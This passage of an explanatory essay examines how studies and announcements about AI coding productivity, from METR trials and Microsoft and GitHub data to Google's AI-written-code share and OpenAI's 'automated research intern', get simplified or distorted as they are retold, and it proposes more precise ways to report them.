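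However, a cutoff of one hour saved selects long tasks as well as tasks that suit AI. A 50-minute bug that a developer expected to fix in five minutes with AI would fall below it, while a 20-hour bug forecast to take 19 hours with AI would qualify. TFD also chose the cutoff after some experimentation, favouring one that gave a larger difference, and published no confidence intervals. The gap between 5 and 12 percent could be due to chance.

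The re-analysis can't recover the tasks that developers never submitted. To illustrate how much those tasks might matter, TFD assumed that half of the possible data was missing and that AI helped more in the missing half. This raised the estimated saving to 20 percent, but TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect and does not present the result as a best guess.

### Company data from early 2026

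Companies can measure a tool's effect without asking developers to work without AI by comparing those who adopt the tool with those who don't. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They estimated how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the agents, based on the output of engineers who had never used either one. The adopters merged 24 percent more than that estimate, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent.

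AI had already been available in these engineers' code editors for years. The 24 percent is therefore the gain from adding a newer kind of AI tool, and the study does not measure the difference between working with AI and without it. The gain showed no clear sign of fading over the four months, whereas in an earlier study of Cursor, an initial rise in output disappeared within three months.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared weeks when the same engineer used agents more or less often. Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50 percent more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. A manager might conclude that daily use raises output by half.

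That could be wrong. An engineer working through the ten bugs might use an agent every day in a week of small bugs and hardly at all in a week spent on the 20-hour one. The engineer would merge far more pull requests in the first week even if the agent saved no time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that weeks of heavy use may contain lighter tasks, so they treat this result as an association and do not claim the extra use caused all the extra output.

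In Microsoft's study, engineers merged 25 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11 percent more in weeks when they used Claude Code. These figures don't establish a general ranking of the two agents. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used them for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's own systems better. Microsoft also has an interest in the result, because it owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI.

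Some of the new output was work nobody would have done before. In a survey of people who had attended an internal event about agents, one developer described splitting a huge test project into five files, a change they said they "never would have taken on in the past". In a count of pull requests, this change counts the same as a corrected typo. METR's trials probably would not have included it, because developers chose jobs they were prepared to do without AI. But if the job had never seemed worth doing by hand, it may be worth less to the company than the time it would once have taken.

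A large rise in pull requests could simply mean that developers are dividing their work into smaller pieces. *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, from DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developer productivity, describes a study with evidence against that explanation. The study found the strongest effects for larger pull requests, which changed seven or more files. However, the number of files can exaggerate the size of a change, as it did for the flight software.

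### From lines of code to software that people use

The choice of what to count can matter more than any of these adjustments. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table shows the estimated effects of interactive agents, which work alongside the developer. A release is a numbered version of a program, packaged for people to use.

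| What the researchers counted | Change after adopting an interactive agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% |
| Pull requests | +65% |
| Releases | +20% |

The first and last rows describe the same developers, but a company selling an agent could report the first as an eightfold increase in productivity, while a sceptic could cite the last as evidence that agents make little difference.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the row-to-row decline to the work people still have to do. An agent can write code quickly, but someone has to review it, decide what belongs in the next version and prepare the release. If those steps take as long as before, they limit how much software gets released.

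Some of the extra lines may also have been unnecessary, since agents often write longer code than people do for the same job. The averages in the table imply about five times as many lines per pull request as before, so a pull request may not remain a stable unit of work once developers use agents. Counting pull requests understates the gain if the larger ones contain more useful changes, but if they are mostly padding, it leaves out the extra code that somebody will have to maintain.

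Developers choose when to adopt an agent, and some may do so just as they start a busy new project. The researchers reduced this problem by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, but they could not assign the tools at random. Their main data also comes from public repositories, so the results may not apply to software that companies build for internal use.

The researchers then looked at what happened after release in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest number of users.

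These figures support the claim that people are publishing more apps, but not the claim that AI has led to more apps that many people use. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and we can't tell which from the data. An app can also serve its purpose with few users. A vocabulary quiz that a teacher builds for one class adds almost nothing to such totals, even if all 25 pupils use it.

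## How labels change between the evidence and the public claim

Most people who repeat a figure about AI coding have read only a summary of the study it came from, or a headline based on that summary. Each writer along the way had to shorten the result, often by cutting the words that describe the tasks, the people and the date.

### METR's trials, retold in both directions

In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. METR's 2026 follow-up shortened this to "a 20% slowdown in completing tasks among experienced open-source developers", which omits the developers' familiarity with the projects.

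A blogger's version, in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*, drops more. The blogger recalls that "developers who used AI tools were 20% slower than those who didn't". This makes the result sound broader because it omits that the developers were experienced and working on their own code. It also implies that METR compared two separate groups, when the same 16 people worked both with and without AI. The evidence then sounds weaker, because readers might suspect that the weaker developers had chosen to use AI.

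The shortest version, "AI slows developers down", also omits the date. The date matters because METR wrote in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. People kept citing the slowdown, and at least one blogger reported that the follow-up had left it unchanged. The 19 percent slowdown is still good evidence about early 2025, but it understates what the agents of late 2026 can do, particularly for someone starting a new app.

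*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), another blog post, mentions posts claiming that the same METR follow-up showed "an 18% productivity boost". METR did estimate that developers took 18 percent less time with AI, but that estimate covered only the ten returning developers and was compatible with no effect. Its estimate for new developers was much smaller. By omitting this and METR's warning that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much the effect had grown, the claim greatly overstates how certain the estimate was. It also confuses time with output. Someone who needs 18 percent less time gets about 22 percent more done per hour, so the claim slightly understates the estimated gain.

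A writer can repeat a warning without letting it affect the conclusion. The first blogger quoted METR's sentence about very weak evidence in full, then wrote that the rise in productivity seemed "actually pretty significant now".

The blogger who corrected the 18 percent claim also exaggerated, writing that METR "couldn't complete" the experiment and that developers are "so reliant on AI that they won't work without it". But METR published results from more than 800 tasks and judged that the refusals affected a minority of developers and tasks.

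METR thinks AI could help much more with the work missing from its data, so the true gain may still be 18 percent or more, even if the claim goes beyond the evidence.

### "AI writes most of our code"

Suppose the town library's programmer merges ten changes in a month. One is a 910-line page for renewing loans, which an agent wrote while the programmer spent two days correcting it. The other nine changes are ten lines each. The agent wrote four of them, including two from a single request, and the programmer wrote five.

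| What the library counts | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Merged lines that the agent wrote | 95 |
| Merged changes that the agent wrote | 50 |
| Merged changes that the agent wrote from a single request | 20 |

An announcement that AI writes 95 percent of the library's code would be true, but a reader might conclude that the library hardly needs a programmer. None of these figures includes code that the agent generated and the programmer threw away, so counting all generated lines would give yet another figure.

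In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Engineers had to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The phrase "AI writes 75% of Google's code" leaves out this approval. It also drops the word "new", so it seems to include the large amount of code Google had before these tools existed.

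Google's October safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), addressed how far AI was automating the company's own AI research and found that "humans remain involved". Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that, as of September, AI had completed 91.3 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. But only 11.9 percent of merge requests (also called pull requests) were "fully autonomous", and the other 88.1 percent needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

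A change counts as "fully autonomous" here if people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions, so it could qualify even after a correction. Three short messages about the wording of a comment would apparently put a change in the 88.1 percent, along with changes whose central parts a researcher rewrote by hand. Treating that figure as the share of changes that AI cannot make would understate AI's ability, because staff may have guided agents through work that the agents could have finished alone. It would overstate AI's ability to treat the 91.3 percent as the share of programming that no longer needs people.

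The same report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. About six weeks later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The newspaper explained the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but AI could do more of the work without speeding up the whole process if other steps, such as waiting for computing power, still limit the overall speed. Huxiu's headline, which asks whether we are finished now that AI has begun to "improve itself", doesn't mention the scientists, although the article argues that they are still essential.

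A retelling can also combine two sound figures into a misleading claim. Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, summarizes the situation as "Google's AI writes 75% of its code, but only 55% passes security checks". The 55 percent comes from a 2025 report on AI-generated code in general by Veracode, a software security company. The report did not measure the code that Google's engineers had approved. Blake attributes both figures correctly in the article, but someone who read only the summary would think that nearly half of Google's AI-written code was insecure.

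Comparing companies by these percentages is also risky. EconoTimes contrasts Google's 75 percent with a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. The survey's 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. That category is broader than Google's, and the 42 percent relies on respondents' own estimates, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't show how far ahead Google is.

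A high share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean that companies produce much more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 companies. They found that AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

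### A score at a model launch

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced it as "our frontier model for real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". "Real-world coding" is an even looser label than "debugging" because it could cover every job in this field.

The score reported for the model measured something much narrower. *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 77.9 percent on version 1.1 of DeepSWE. If that version still consists of 113 long tasks written from scratch, the score corresponds to solving 88 of them, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

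The headline omits the tasks and calls the score an "Agent Win". The result is good evidence that the model can complete long, self-contained assignments. But many readers would also expect real-world coding to include working out what a vague complaint means or keeping a bank's payment system running for a year, and the result provides little evidence that the model could do either.

The label "win" also leaves out how competing models performed. Cross notes that Gemini 4 Argon was several points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an independent index of general intelligence. But that index combines many abilities, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is worse at programming.

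Launch announcements often include warnings. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in April 2026 because "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic had a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around it. A footnote in the original announcement wouldn't help a director who sees only the presentation.

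Some announcements include scores that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose what was in the benchmark. The rise may be genuine, but buyers cannot tell whether the tasks resemble their own work.

### The "automated research intern"

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern,’ and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the target, defined the term, and judged its own success using its own data.

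The definition is more careful than the title, but it doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so a system could be said to meet it whether it finished one three-day task in ten or nine in ten. The definition also allows any amount of human direction, and people had stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' agents into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August output had grown in every phase, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured the amount of text, which may understate the importance of planning, since a one-sentence decision can lead to thousands of lines of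 code. Even so, the work the title covers is mostly carrying out research that people have chosen. OpenAI confirms that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* repeats the label "automated research intern" unchanged in its headline and gives the definition near the top of the article. Someone who reads only the headline may picture a junior colleague who could take a vague assignment and return a week later with a finding.

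TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern' to carry out menial tasks*, by contrast, understates the work by calling it menial. A well-defined task need not be menial, and few people would use that word for several days of a skilled researcher's work. OpenAI also reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, that attendance fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that agents had taken over some work that used to require specialists.

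According to the same announcement, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns that the figure measures only how long agents ran, though it sounds close to research going three times as fast. A researcher who starts four agents on the same bug for two hours adds a full agent-workday, even if all four fail. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise treats the figure as the amount of work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures.

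### How to state a claim precisely

A precise claim gives the result, the task label, the task sample, the human completion time, the specification, the acceptance criterion, and the model and date. The table does this for two of the claims above. For the research intern claim, it uses OpenAI's later figures for work that agents did without help.

| Part | "AI slows developers down" | "OpenAI has an automated research intern" |
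|---|---|---|
| Task label | Open-source programming | Research tasks |
| Task sample | 246 jobs that 16 experienced developers chose from their own large projects | Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents |
| Human completion time | Two hours on average | Four to eight hours, by estimate |
| Specification | The developer's own description and knowledge of the project | The researcher's request, with no help afterwards |
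| Acceptance criterion | The developer finished the job, including changes that reviewers wanted | OpenAI's estimate of whether the agent succeeded |
| Model and date | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, early 2025 | OpenAI's coding agents, October 2026 |
| Result | 19 percent more time with AI than without | 35 percent completed |

The first claim could then read:

In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on two-hour tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. They took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The times include making changes that reviewers asked for.

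The second could read:

In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed an estimated 35 percent of the tasks from its researchers that would take a person four to eight hours, working only from the researcher's request.

The tasks in the second version are shorter than those in the definition of the intern. To support "a few days", a writer would need a success rate for tasks of that length.

Filling in the parts also shows what is unknown. For Gemini 4 Argon's DeepSWE score, a writer would struggle to say how long the tasks take a person, because the benchmark's makers don't record each task's difficulty. "Long programming tasks, of unknown length for a person" is clumsy, but it stops readers from assuming a length.

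### Proposals for better reporting

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for benchmarks. Whoever publishes a score would also publish the results of any audit, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. It would have helped with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI published its conclusions about broken tasks but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score with the broken tasks removed.

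Audits are expensive. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which would take about 700 hours of skilled work at half an hour per review. A large company can afford this more easily than a university group, so a strict rule might leave fewer independent benchmarks. Publishing unstated requirements, such as the function names that the tests expect, would help people interpret old scores, but future models could learn the names from the published list.

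Companies also have secrets to protect. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Benchmark makers could similarly publish the number of faulty tasks and the kinds of fault, and let an outside auditor see the rest. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would know what was missing.

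Shayanfar and colleagues recommend reporting resolve rates separately for meaningful groups of tasks, with the number attempted and resolved in each. This takes little extra work, since whoever ran the benchmark already has the results. A team that mostly makes small fixes could then ignore the score for large features. But scores for small groups are unreliable. If a benchmark of 100 tasks is split into ten equal groups, a score of 70 percent in one group has a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points. A company also has more scores to choose from when there are more groups, so it should choose the groups before testing and publish the results for all of them.

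They also advise teams to test agents on their own completed changes. A team would collect past requests from the kinds of work it wants to delegate, along with the code before each change, the accepted patch, the tests, and the information the developers had at the start. It would compare the profile of those changes with public benchmarks, run the complete agent on them, and inspect unusual patches. Changes without a usable request or test should stay on the list, marked as gaps, because dropping them could make the evaluation easier than the real work.

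This comes closest to answering most buyers' question, but it also takes them the most work. Shayanfar and colleagues have not measured how much effort it takes or tested whether it leads to better decisions. The town library may have only a dozen past changes with good tests, which is too few to tell two similar agents apart. A hospital whose records system freezes for an unknown reason has no accepted patch for that bug, so its most important problem would remain a gap on the list.

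Journalists and developers could rightly object that a headline has no room for seven items. Short labels also work well among people who already know the details they leave out. When two programmers on the same team say an agent is good at refactoring, both know which program they mean and what their reviewers will accept.

But a precise headline often takes little more space than a vague one. "AI slowed experienced developers in early 2025" is only three words longer than "AI slows developers down", and it restores the two qualifiers that matter most to a reader deciding whether to use AI now. Udinmwen's article on OpenAI's research tasks has appeared under several headlines. In one, agents finish 46 percent of "multi-hour" tasks, a label that also covers the longer tasks, where they succeeded only 35 percent of the time. In another, they complete nearly half of "two-to-four-hour" tasks,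 which is correct and barely longer.
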